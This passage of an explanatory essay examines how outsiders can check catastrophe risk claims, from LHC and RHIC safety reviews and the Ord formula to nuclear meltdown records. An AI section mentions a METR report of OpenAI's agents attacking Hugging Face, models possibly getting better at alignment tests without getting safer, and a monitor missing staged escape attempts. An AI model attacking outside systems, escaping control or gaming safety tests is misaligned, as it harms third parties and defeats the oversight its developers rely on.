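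The people who assess the risk often have a stake in the project. According to Johnson, all five members of the group that wrote CERN's 2008 safety report came from the laboratory's Theory Division. Giddings, who wrote the main black hole paper with one of them, did not work for CERN but expected to take up a visiting position there. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had raised a similar concern about the RHIC panel. Bringing in particle physicists from elsewhere might not have helped much, because nearly everyone in the field knows, or wants to know, everyone else.

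In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". Johnson takes this as a sign that the reviews lacked detachment. It could equally mean that Ellis thought cosmic rays had answered the question long ago. Ellis added that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its argument.

A catastrophe that destroyed the Earth would also kill CERN's physicists, which is a good reason to doubt that they hid a danger they believed in. It is a weaker reason to rule out wishful thinking, because someone who has spent years waiting for a machine has a motive to find its safety argument convincing and may not notice the bias.

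Johnson suggests looking for this bias by comparing experts' opinions about their own projects with their opinions about other people's. In one book, the physicist Lisa Randall supported the LHC and held that the public could rely on experts about black holes, but she also blamed the financial crisis partly on experts who ignored unlikely events, and observed that experts have conflicts of interest. She wrote that she did not quite know how to deal with this tension. In *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, Johnson (2021) recommends that judges examine conflicts of interest, institutional pressures and untested assumptions. A judge could do this without a catastrophe estimate, but would need to know who made the assessment and how.

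Experts can also be wrong without being biased. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Reviewers had missed the mistake in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002, although they had good reason to want the magnets to work.

Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who criticised the RHIC reviews, proposed having two teams examine such experiments, one arguing that they are dangerous and the other that they are safe. Kent and Plaga did something like the first team's job without being asked, and the physicists they criticised responded to both. An appointed team would have more time and better access to the data. But its members would probably come from the same community, and their instructions would give them a reason to exaggerate the danger. Outsiders would need to see both teams' arguments and calculations,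 because they could not judge from a verdict alone whether the losing side had argued well.

### Comparing, testing and correcting a number

Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, so that physicists could not pick a standard their machine already met. Such a limit is useful only if the risk estimate is also a number, because "no conceivable danger" cannot be compared with 10⁻¹⁵.

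People can also test a number against later events. The Cassini probe flew past Earth in August 1999 carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. NASA had published odds of less than one in a million that it would accidentally enter the atmosphere during the flyby, and a federal court had considered quantified risks of this kind when it refused to stop the launch. Five weeks after the flyby, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team had supplied thruster data in imperial units and another had read them as metric. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* compares the two cases. The loss of a different spacecraft doesn't refute the Cassini figure, but it suggests that NASA's navigators were more fallible than such a figure implied. Critics would have had much less to test if NASA had only called the risk "remote".

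A published calculation also lets readers find mistakes, including those made by critics. Kent's 2015 note, which corrects one of his bounds, contains another error. He multiplies 1 in 10,000 by e⁻¹, or about 0.368, and gives the result as 1 in 36,788. Because he shows the calculation, readers can see that the result should be about 1 in 27,000, though the error doesn't affect his argument.

CERN's physicists learned a different lesson from RHIC. After Ellis spoke to his colleagues about the LHC's safety in 2008, an audience member remarked that he had "very wisely" not used the word "probability", and Ellis agreed. The audience member explained that once people talk about probabilities, critics can easily argue that the experiment isn't worthwhile because the possible harm is so large. Kent had made more or less this argument.

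According to Johnson, Ellis also described how he had dealt with Martin Rees, who had put the risk from the LHC at no more than 1 in 50 million. Ellis got Rees to state that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Ellis told his colleagues that he was keeping the statement in his mail until the issue came up again. Rees's figure equals Dar's bound of 2 in 100 million for a different collider, so Rees may have been repeating it. If so, Ellis was right to correct him, but the correction would have been more useful in public.

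### Asking AI developers for their leaders' estimates

The case for numbers led one participant in an online discussion to propose that every AI developer publish a page stating how large its leaders think the risk is. The proposer included a template and made clear that its numbers were made up. In the template, a developer's leaders put the chance of AI killing more than a billion people at around 10 percent, and the chance of their own AI doing so within five years at around 3 percent. They give separate figures for an AI taking over a large part of the world mostly on its own and for an AI helping terrorists kill more than a billion people.

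The template specifies the harm, while companies that talk of "catastrophe" often do not. But it gives a time period for only one of its figures, and it gives no conditions for any of them, such as whether the developer goes on to improve its safeguards. Since the figures would be best estimates and not bounds, multiplying each probability by its death toll would give expected deaths. A 3 percent chance of killing at least a billion people means at least 30 million expected deaths. A developer could also satisfy the proposal with very low figures. The proposer would have welcomed that too, because everyone could then see where the disagreement was.

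Participants also worried about losing business to rivals that didn't publish estimates, and competition law might stop developers from agreeing to publish on the same day. Chief executives already give such figures in interviews. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI at around 25 percent, with no obvious harm to his company's sales. An official page would still be useful because a company could define its terms there and revise the figures as its evidence changed.

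A percentage from a company's leaders is only as good as their reasons for it, however, as Compton's three in a million shows.

### Evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives priority to the evidence. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, but she wrote in her own name. By September 2026 several leading figures in the industry wanted to slow AI development, and people were discussing how outsiders might verify companies' commitments and audit their safety policies. Cotra thinks these discussions are premature because AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

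The science is still young, which is part of the difficulty. Companies report how their models do on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. No one can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might start to improve themselves rapidly.

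Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence, and investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. She calls this "evidence transparency". Outsiders would still have to trust that an investigator was not lying, but they could judge what the findings meant.

Cotra expects this to help AI companies learn from each other. Competitors struggle to share detailed information in private, for social and legal reasons, so they rely on what the others publish. She often talks to researchers at AI companies who read their rivals' reports to see how they monitor their models, but the reports usually lack practical detail. With enough detail, a company could copy a safety measure and find out whether it worked on its own systems.

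Scientists outside the companies would benefit too. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain than company employees from developing AI quickly. Cotra thinks they would strike a different balance between safety and speed if they could take part in setting standards. At present they know too little about what happens inside the companies. Johnson found a different problem at CERN, where outsiders could read the safety papers but few of the people able to assess them were independent.

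Publishing evidence also lets readers judge the evaluator's work. If an evaluator visits a company and reports only that the risk is low, readers can't tell whether it investigated thoroughly or was too friendly to the company. METR, Cotra's employer, stands to gain from greater demand for outside investigations, but her proposal would also make METR's own mistakes easier to find.

Cotra accepts that companies will need to redact trade secrets and that investigators have limited time. METR's report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explained its methods but omitted its prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

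The RHIC case partly supports her argument. Kent needed the lunar counts in the 1999 review to show how thin the "comfortable margin" was, but he is a theoretical physicist, and few of the officials or journalists who read the review could have done the same.

Suppose an AI developer announces a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model will escape human control this year and cause a catastrophe. Readers can compare this figure with a limit on acceptable risk, but they don't know whether it comes from tests or from an informal poll of managers. Now suppose the developer publishes only its test results, in which its monitoring system missed 3 of 100 staged escape attempts. Readers can criticise the tests, but they can't tell how much danger the developer sees in a 3 percent miss rate, because they don't know how likely it thinks a real attempt is. If the developer publishes both, readers can infer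 that likelihood. Assuming that any missed attempt would end in catastrophe, a 3 percent miss rate gives a total risk of 1 in 1,000 only if the chance of a real attempt is about 1 in 30. Critics can then ask the developer to justify that figure.

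## Reconstructing an estimate from the safety argument itself

When an organisation publishes a safety argument but no catastrophe estimate, an outsider can still ask how likely the argument is to be wrong, and how dangerous the project would be if it were. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of a black hole disaster at the LHC because they had concluded that observations of stars rule one out. That conclusion depends on a long calculation, and good physicists sometimes make mistakes in those. Ord and colleagues expressed this worry as a formula and used the LHC as their test case.

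### The formula, term by term

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The rules of probability then give:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X) is the overall probability of the catastrophe, which is what the public wants to know. P(X|A) is its probability if the argument is sound. A safety assessment can supply only this figure, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure. P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A), the probability that it is unsound, is 1 − P(A). P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

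P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument contains a mistake, may be far below 1. If an engineer's proof that a bridge will stand contains a mistake, the bridge will probably stand anyway. The formula therefore multiplies the chance of a mistake by P(X|not A).

Physicists who conclude that a disaster is impossible are setting P(X|A) to zero. P(X) can still be above zero, because they may be wrong.

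Suppose a safety panel calculates that an experiment has a 1 in a trillion chance of killing everyone. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying those two figures gives 1 in a billion, and adding the panel's 1 in a trillion hardly changes this. The reader's estimate is therefore about a thousand times the panel's. In a population of 8 billion, that means about 8 expected deaths, compared with 0.008 using the panel's figure.

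The panel's number has almost no effect on the result. If the panel had calculated 1 in a quadrillion, the reader would still have arrived at about 1 in a billion. The result depends on the reader's own figure for the risk if the argument fails, as shown in the table, which keeps the panel's figure at 1 in a trillion and the chance of argument failure at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Total probability | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
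|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2 in 1 trillion | 0.016 |

Doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it, but when a panel claims 1 in a trillion, almost any figure a reader might choose for P(X|not A) is higher, so the doubt raises the total. The correction matters much less for larger risks. In an example from Ord and colleagues, it changes 10 percent to 10.001 percent.

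### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers take a theory of gravity, build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, and calculate their paths. P(A) is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculation is correct. A theory or model is adequate if it is accurate enough for the purpose. Newtonian mechanics, for instance, is adequate for many purposes but not for working out how electrons behave in an atom.

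Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed because its theory was incomplete. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954, knew the relevant theory but used too narrow a model, which ignored how lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, would react in the explosion. The yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

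Nobody has reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff also have a strong reason to get the arithmetic right. Studies suggest staff get the dose wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt they are many orders of magnitude more accurate, and consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their strangelet bound of 2 in a billion a year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the bound.

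Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often whole papers are flawed. In *How many scientific papers should be retracted?*, Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007) studied the biomedical research database MEDLINE, where journals had retracted 6.3 papers in 100,000. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Since many flawed papers are never retracted, Ord and colleagues concluded that the chance of argument failure is above 1 in 1,000 for many arguments.

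Later evidence both strengthens and weakens this conclusion. Journals have retracted 6 in 10,000 of the 24.5 million papers that the biomedical index PubMed added between 1999 and 2022, according to *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*. That is nearly ten times the earlier raw rate. But honest mistakes account for a smaller share of retractions than Ord and colleagues thought. They cited a study that attributed 62 percent to unintentional error, whereas *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, a review of 2,047 retracted papers, attributes 21 percent to error and 67 percent to misconduct. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) puts the share of retraction notices that cite errors or unreliable results at 27 percent. If about a quarter of retractions are for error, Cokol's range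 falls to roughly 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 400. One in 1,000 is still a plausible figure for argument failure, but the retraction data no longer suggest that it is a minimum.

These figures come mostly from biomedicine, which may be a poor guide to physics. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found the highest retraction rates mostly in medical and biological fields. Authors in other fields also withdraw papers. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) draws on 6,018 preprints that their authors withdrew for critical errors, including mistakes in proofs.

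Errors in physics can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) rewrote a widely cited 2006 particle physics paper in a programming language that checks every logical step. Tooby-Smith chose the paper partly because it seemed likely to be right, but its main theorem turned out to be false, and apparently nobody had noticed in twenty years. The theorem fails only in borderline cases, so Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work. The 2006 paper was one of the first research papers in physics that anyone had tried to check this way, and one case can't establish an error rate.

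### The figure nobody has measured

Ord and colleagues asked how low two probabilities would have to be for the LHC's risk to be acceptable: the chance that CERN's safety argument was flawed, and the chance of a disaster if it was. They did not claim to know the probability of a disaster. With a world population of 6.5 billion and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the product of the two has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's contains a serious error, the chance of disaster when the argument fails has to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without an argument for it, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word. They wanted people from several disciplines to estimate the missing quantities before the LHC ran.

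Schneier (2009) quoted the paper's abstract in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, a post on his security blog, and a reader replied with a parody. The reader imagined a theory that all matter would turn into pencil if someone dropped a pencil fast enough. In the parody, the physicists' arguments against this theory have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the theory has a 1 in 10 chance of being true if they are. Dropping a pencil therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. The reader put the expected deaths in the millions, but the correct figure for 6 billion people is 60,000.

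The error in the parody is the 1 in 10. Finding a mistake in a refutation of the pencil theory gives people no more reason to believe the theory than they had before reading the refutation. P(X|not A) should therefore be close to the probability a well-informed person would have given without the argument, which for the pencil is practically zero. Ord and colleagues add that *not* dropping a pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

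This reasoning supports CERN's case for the LHC more than Ord and colleagues allow. A physicist who had never read the white dwarf calculation would still have strong theoretical reasons to expect black holes to evaporate, and might put the chance of disaster far below 0.15 percent. But those reasons could also be wrong, and nobody has a record of similar cases from which to estimate how often such reasons are. Ord and colleagues were right that the safety report did not supply P(X|not A). Their suggestion that this probability should not be assumed to be below 0.15 percent is also a judgment, and the conclusion about the LHC depends on it.

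Ord and colleagues accept that their argument might be flawed, but show that this matters less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the argument is wrong and a reported risk of 1 in a billion should stand, and a 10 percent chance that it is right and the risk should be 1 in a million. The combined probability is still about 1 in 10 million. This answers doubts about the method, but not the complaint that the 1 in a million figure was a guess.

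### Several arguments at once

An organisation can reduce the chance of argument failure by offering more than one argument. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and their failures are independent, both fail only once in a million cases. A third such argument lowers this to once in a billion. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for layering their arguments in this way. Evidence from the stars is needed only if black holes fail to evaporate and can also lose their electric charge.

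Multiplying the arguments' chances of failure works only if they fail independently. Suppose three arguments would all fail if a shared assumption were false, and that assumption has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. The chance that all three fail is then at least 1 in 10,000, however good they are otherwise. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, which would catch arithmetic mistakes but could leave a shared theoretical assumption unchecked.

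The Earth's 4.6 billion years of survival are weak evidence of safety on their own, even if they seem to offer an independent argument that needs very little theory, because people can only ever find that they have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, the extended version of their paper, note that people would still find this if vacuum decay typically wiped out a region of space every 10,000 years and the Earth had been extraordinarily lucky.

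For most disasters, other planets and stars provide better evidence. No planet in the solar system has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and very old stars are still shining. Nobody could see vacuum decay coming, so for that case Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

If vacuum decay strikes a given region of space once every τ years on average, the chance that the region survives for t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, hardly any regions last long enough to form planets late, so nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of when habitable planets form, multiplied it by this survival probability, and calculated what fraction of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth did. For τ below 1.1 billion years, that fraction was less than 0.1 percent.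 They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found a mistake in the original argument. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet. If catastrophes strike only existing planets, and at a constant rate, they destroy early-forming and late-forming planets equally often over any length of time, so the Earth's formation date does not indicate how common such catastrophes are. The extended paper thanks Kent for pointing out loopholes and relies on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets. Its bound on vacuum decay therefore seems to survive this objection.

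The bound covers catastrophes that occur naturally, so applying it to an experiment requires showing that the same process happens in nature at least as often. Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the Brookhaven review for the claim that natural collisions would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. They therefore divided 1 in a billion by 1,000 to get an upper bound of 1 in a trillion a year. Kent replied that on the review's own most cautious assumptions the ratio is only 10, which would give 1 in 10 billion. He also objected to calling 1 in a trillion "reassuringly small", because it is a thousand times the limit he had derived from radiation policy. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not generally apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as extinction from engineered microbes.

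### Whether ordinary error rates fit a reviewed report

Johnson expected CERN to object that retraction rates are a poor guide to the reliability of Giddings and Mangano's paper because it had received far more scrutiny than most. The objection is reasonable, but scrutiny helps only if the people checking have the right training, and Johnson thought few physicists had both the ability and the incentive to check it.

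Several papers on collider safety have contained mistakes. Dar and colleagues misinterpreted their own bound, and the Brookhaven panel had to rewrite its review. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for the problem with using survival as evidence. The first version of their own paper then needed correcting. Significant mistakes plainly occur in more than 1 in 1,000 of these papers, even though the subject was important and the physicists were distinguished. But none of the corrections gave a positive reason to expect a disaster.

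The record therefore suggests a higher value for P(not A) and a lower one for P(X|not A). Both estimates have to use the same definition of failure. Most significant mistakes are probably harmless, while mistakes that destroy the case for safety are rarer but more worrying. Combining the high rate of ordinary mistakes with the danger of a complete collapse of the argument exaggerates the risk.

### Four questions for a judge

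A judge asked to stop the LHC is in a worse position than Ord and colleagues, who could at least follow the physics in outline. Even with a probability, the judge would have to weigh it against the size of the loss. Johnson shows that the usual methods of valuing a loss help little. At $5 million a life, the loss of 6 billion people comes to $30 quadrillion. Counting every year of human life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable raises the figure to nearly $4 septillion. Yet American common law awards no damages for death itself, so a quick end to the world might count as no loss.

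Johnson proposes that judges instead ask four questions about the science and the scientists, one for each of four ways an assurance of safety can go wrong.

**Defective theory.** A judge should trust a theory less if it is new or if physicists are still arguing about it. CERN's John Ellis called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject". Johnson lists two assurances that did not last: that accelerators could not make black holes, and that any black holes would evaporate. William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned evaporation in 2004, and CERN then looked for an argument that did not need it. Johnson takes this history as a reason to doubt the white dwarf argument too. But Unruh did not show that black holes fail to evaporate, and CERN replaced its argument with a stronger one, so the history is also evidence that criticism was working.

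A safety argument with a sound theory can still fail through faulty work, because scientists can use bad data or make unwarranted assumptions. A judge who can't check an argument's steps and assumptions can still ask how many there are. Giddings and Mangano cited only one observational paper, published in 2007, for five of the eight white dwarfs they relied on. If that paper is wrong, their argument rests on the other three. Johnson adds that the astronomers could hardly have known that anyone would use their measurements to judge the safety of the Earth, and might have taken more care if they had.

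Honest scientists can fool themselves, especially when they have spent years on a project and their colleagues all agree. Johnson gives an example from particle physics, in which researchers looking for free quarks got results that matched the electric charges they expected. When they repeated the calculations with a random number hidden in the data until the end, the match disappeared. A judge can ask whether CERN used similar precautions, and whether physicists with doubts felt able to express them.

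**Bias and influence.** Reviewers may have something to gain from a particular answer. Johnson points out that a drug company would cause a scandal if it relied on its own employees to certify a drug as safe. A physicist who privately doubts the LHC's safety has little reason to speak up. If the machine runs without incident, the physicist looks foolish, and if the physicist's objection stops it, nobody will know whether the danger was real. Johnson's evidence that physicists tolerate more risk than other people is weaker. He writes that the Brookhaven panel was comfortable with a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the Earth, but that is Kent's uncorrected figure, not the panel's.

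The answers give a judge grounds for granting or refusing an injunction, but not a probability. Johnson thinks serious problems under any one of the four headings could be enough to stop an experiment, at least temporarily. His preliminary view was that the answers looked "unpromising for CERN", although he also thought the odds of a disaster were very slim. These views are consistent because the questions concern how likely the safety argument is to fail, and the answers provide almost no information about the danger if it does. The questions may also be too easy to fail, since most large research projects use new theory, long calculations and reviewers who know each other. A judge would need to compare the LHC with other projects before treating its answers as unusual.

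A court, unlike an outsider with a formula, can order an organisation to hand over internal documents and can question its scientists under oath, which might reveal doubts that were left out of the published report.

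## Reconstructing an estimate from accident records

Outsiders who cannot judge a safety argument, and have no court to open an organisation's files, may still be able to count its accidents. They divide the number of accidents by the exposure, which is the total time during which one could have happened. Ten reactors running for five years, for example, give 50 reactor-years. They then multiply the accident rate by the chance that an accident becomes a catastrophe:

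chance of catastrophe per year = (accidents ÷ exposure) × chance that an accident becomes a catastrophe

Each term adds uncertainty. Serious accidents are rare, so luck has a large effect on the count. If three happen in 1,000 reactor-years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 9 in 1,000. People also disagree about what to count as an accident and whose reactor-years to include. The last term is usually the least certain, because few or no accidents have become catastrophes.

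A record without accidents gives an upper bound on the accident rate, as the Moon's survival did for RHIC. If no accident happens in N years of exposure, the yearly rate is probably below 3/N, because a higher rate would have left less than a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

### A meltdown rate nobody could check

The final version of *The Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published in October 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team calculated this from component failure rates, using event trees, which follow a fault forward to its possible results, and fault trees, which work backward from a result to its possible causes. In its press release, the NRC said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

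After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study dealt poorly with common cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once, and this would make its figure too low. It also gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and this would make its figure too high.

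The accident record was too short to test the study's estimate. The largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years without a melt, which implies an upper limit on the melt rate of about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. That limit is 200 times the study's rate. The US Navy's reactors had run for another 2,000 reactor-years, but the reviewers doubted that these were comparable. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, also doubted that anyone could use the study's method to show with high confidence that the rate was well below the limit set by experience. Lewis agreed in a broadcast interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

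In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Some defenders thought the study had overstated the danger. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the average figure was probably 12 times too high and at most 4 times too low. But it found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which largely supports Lewis's main point.

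Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The plant's feedwater pumps failed, a relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators made the loss worse. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns, and the Lewis group had complained that the NRC gave them too little attention in its research and rules. According to the NRC's own history, the accident revived risk assessment at the agency. Although nobody could verify its overall estimate, WASH-1400 had been useful for finding weak points, as risk analysis later was for the Shuttle.

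### How many meltdowns have there been?

Thirty years later, the accident record was long enough to test such figures. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors where a significant amount of fuel had melted, in 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012. These were two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events over a similar period. The lower figure treats Fukushima as one event.

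WASH-1400's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years gives an expected total of about 0.76 core melts in 15,247 reactor-years. The table compares this with the totals from four ways of counting.

| What counts as an accident | Number | Observed yearly rate per reactor | Chance of at least this many at WASH-1400's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima once | 3 | 1 in 5,082 | 4 percent |
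| The same, with Fukushima's reactors counted separately | 5 | 1 in 3,049 | 1 in 900 |
| All significant melting of fuel, with Fukushima once | 6 | 1 in 2,541 | 1 in 7,000 |
| All significant melting, with Fukushima's reactors counted separately | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 1 in 700,000 |

Raju says it is incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because each reactor there adds its own operating years to the total. Counting each reactor separately is right for calculating how often a reactor melts down. But the probabilities in the last column assume that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The second and fourth rows therefore exaggerate how strongly the record contradicts the study.

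The French accidents raise a different problem, because the 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent melted about 50 kilograms of fuel, much less than the core melt that Rasmussen's team had in mind. His team was also studying American light-water reactors, while Saint-Laurent's were gas-cooled and Chernobyl's was a Soviet design with no American equivalent. American commercial reactors had run for a little under 4,000 reactor-years by 2012, with one meltdown. WASH-1400's rate would give about 0.2 meltdowns over that period and a chance of just under one in five of at least one, so the American record does not refute the study.

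Raju mainly challenged the much lower figures that manufacturers gave for new reactors. Areva, a French company, claimed a yearly core damage rate of 7.08 in 10 million for its EPR design. Raju started by treating all accident rates as equally likely, updated their probabilities using the accident record, and then calculated the probability that the true rate was as low as the manufacturers claimed. For the EPR, this probability was 3 in 10¹⁸, even with Fukushima counted as a single accident.

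This shows that the world's existing reactors have had a much higher accident rate than the one claimed for the EPR. It shows much less about the EPR itself, which has a different design. Raju tried to account for this by modelling safety as improving over time, which raised the probability only to about 1 in 10¹¹. But he assumed that safety had improved at most fiftyfold since the first commercial reactors. Under his model, today's accident rate can therefore be at most about 12 times lower than the historical average. Areva's claimed rate is more than 500 times lower than that average, so Raju's result depends heavily on his assumption. He also dates Three Mile Island to 1977 instead of 1979, though this makes little difference.

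A better reason to distrust the claims is that similar earlier ones turned out badly. In 1966 General Electric reportedly calculated that its reactors had a one in a million chance of catastrophic failure each year, because three major subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years. This assumes that the subsystems fail independently. Three reactors of the company's design melted down at Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators. If each generator independently had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing exactly 12 would have been about 1 in 100 billion.

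Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the calculation of core damage frequency inherently underestimates risk because analysts cannot account for how an event that starts an accident also weakens the protection against it. Accident records include such connections, but only those that have already caused an accident.

### From accidents to disasters

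Most reactor accidents do not become disasters, so an outsider also needs to know how often a small accident turns into a very large one. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 accidents since 1946 at power stations, mines, fuel plants and other nuclear facilities, and gives each a dollar cost that includes $6 million for every death. Accidents costing at least $20 million were happening at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide.

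They then fitted a curve to the costs of accidents since 1980. For an accident that costs at least $20 million, the chance that it costs more than x million dollars is:

P(cost > x) = (20/x)^0.55

On this curve, an accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times as rare. Fukushima cost about $166 billion, and the curve gives a 0.7 percent chance that any one of these accidents would cost that much. At about one accident a year, a disaster on that scale would happen roughly once in 150 years, with a 50 percent chance of one within about a century.

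Wheatley and colleagues reported a 50 percent chance within 50 years, using the top of their range for the accident rate and a heavier-tailed curve for losses above $1.1 billion. They suspected that the worst accidents are "dragon-kings", which grow through runaway failures and are larger than a curve fitted to smaller accidents would predict. Their evidence was reasonably good for releases of radiation but weaker for costs, where it depended on three accidents. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), they expanded the list to 216 accidents and changed the estimate to a 50 percent chance within 60 to 150 years. Both lists end in 2014, so no new accident caused the change.

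The later estimate implies that each reactor has between a 1 in 84,000 and a 1 in 34,000 chance per year of an accident as costly as Fukushima. That is at least ten times the NRC's goal of 1 in a million for a large release of radiation. The comparison is loose, because the estimate measures accidents by cost rather than by radiation released and includes some that happened away from reactors.

The expected yearly loss is even less certain. The fitted curve falls so slowly that its average is infinite, so the estimate depends on the assumed maximum loss. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year. If an accident can cost ten times as much, the expected loss is about $5.5 billion a year. The accident record does not show where the limit is, and the paper points out that there are reactors near New York and Zurich.

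Some nuclear experts object that the industry improves after every accident, so past accidents are a poor guide to the risk at today's plants. After Windscale in 1957, engineers adopted multiple barriers against radiation, and after Three Mile Island, plants got full-scale control room simulators. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty with all their clients and still find stable patterns. They found that accidents became rarer after Chernobyl, but that the rate has been roughly constant since. They did not account for improvements after Fukushima, because too little time had passed to measure them.

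Specialists in probabilistic analysis also attribute the gap between their figures and the accident record to the limited scope of their studies. Many cover only normal operation, or only faults that start inside the plant, so their results do not represent the total risk. This explanation defends the method, but it does not excuse a manufacturer or regulator who quotes a result without stating those limits.

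### An influenza laboratory in Rotterdam

Around 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. After a public outcry, Fouchier and 38 other researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days. They ended the pause a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

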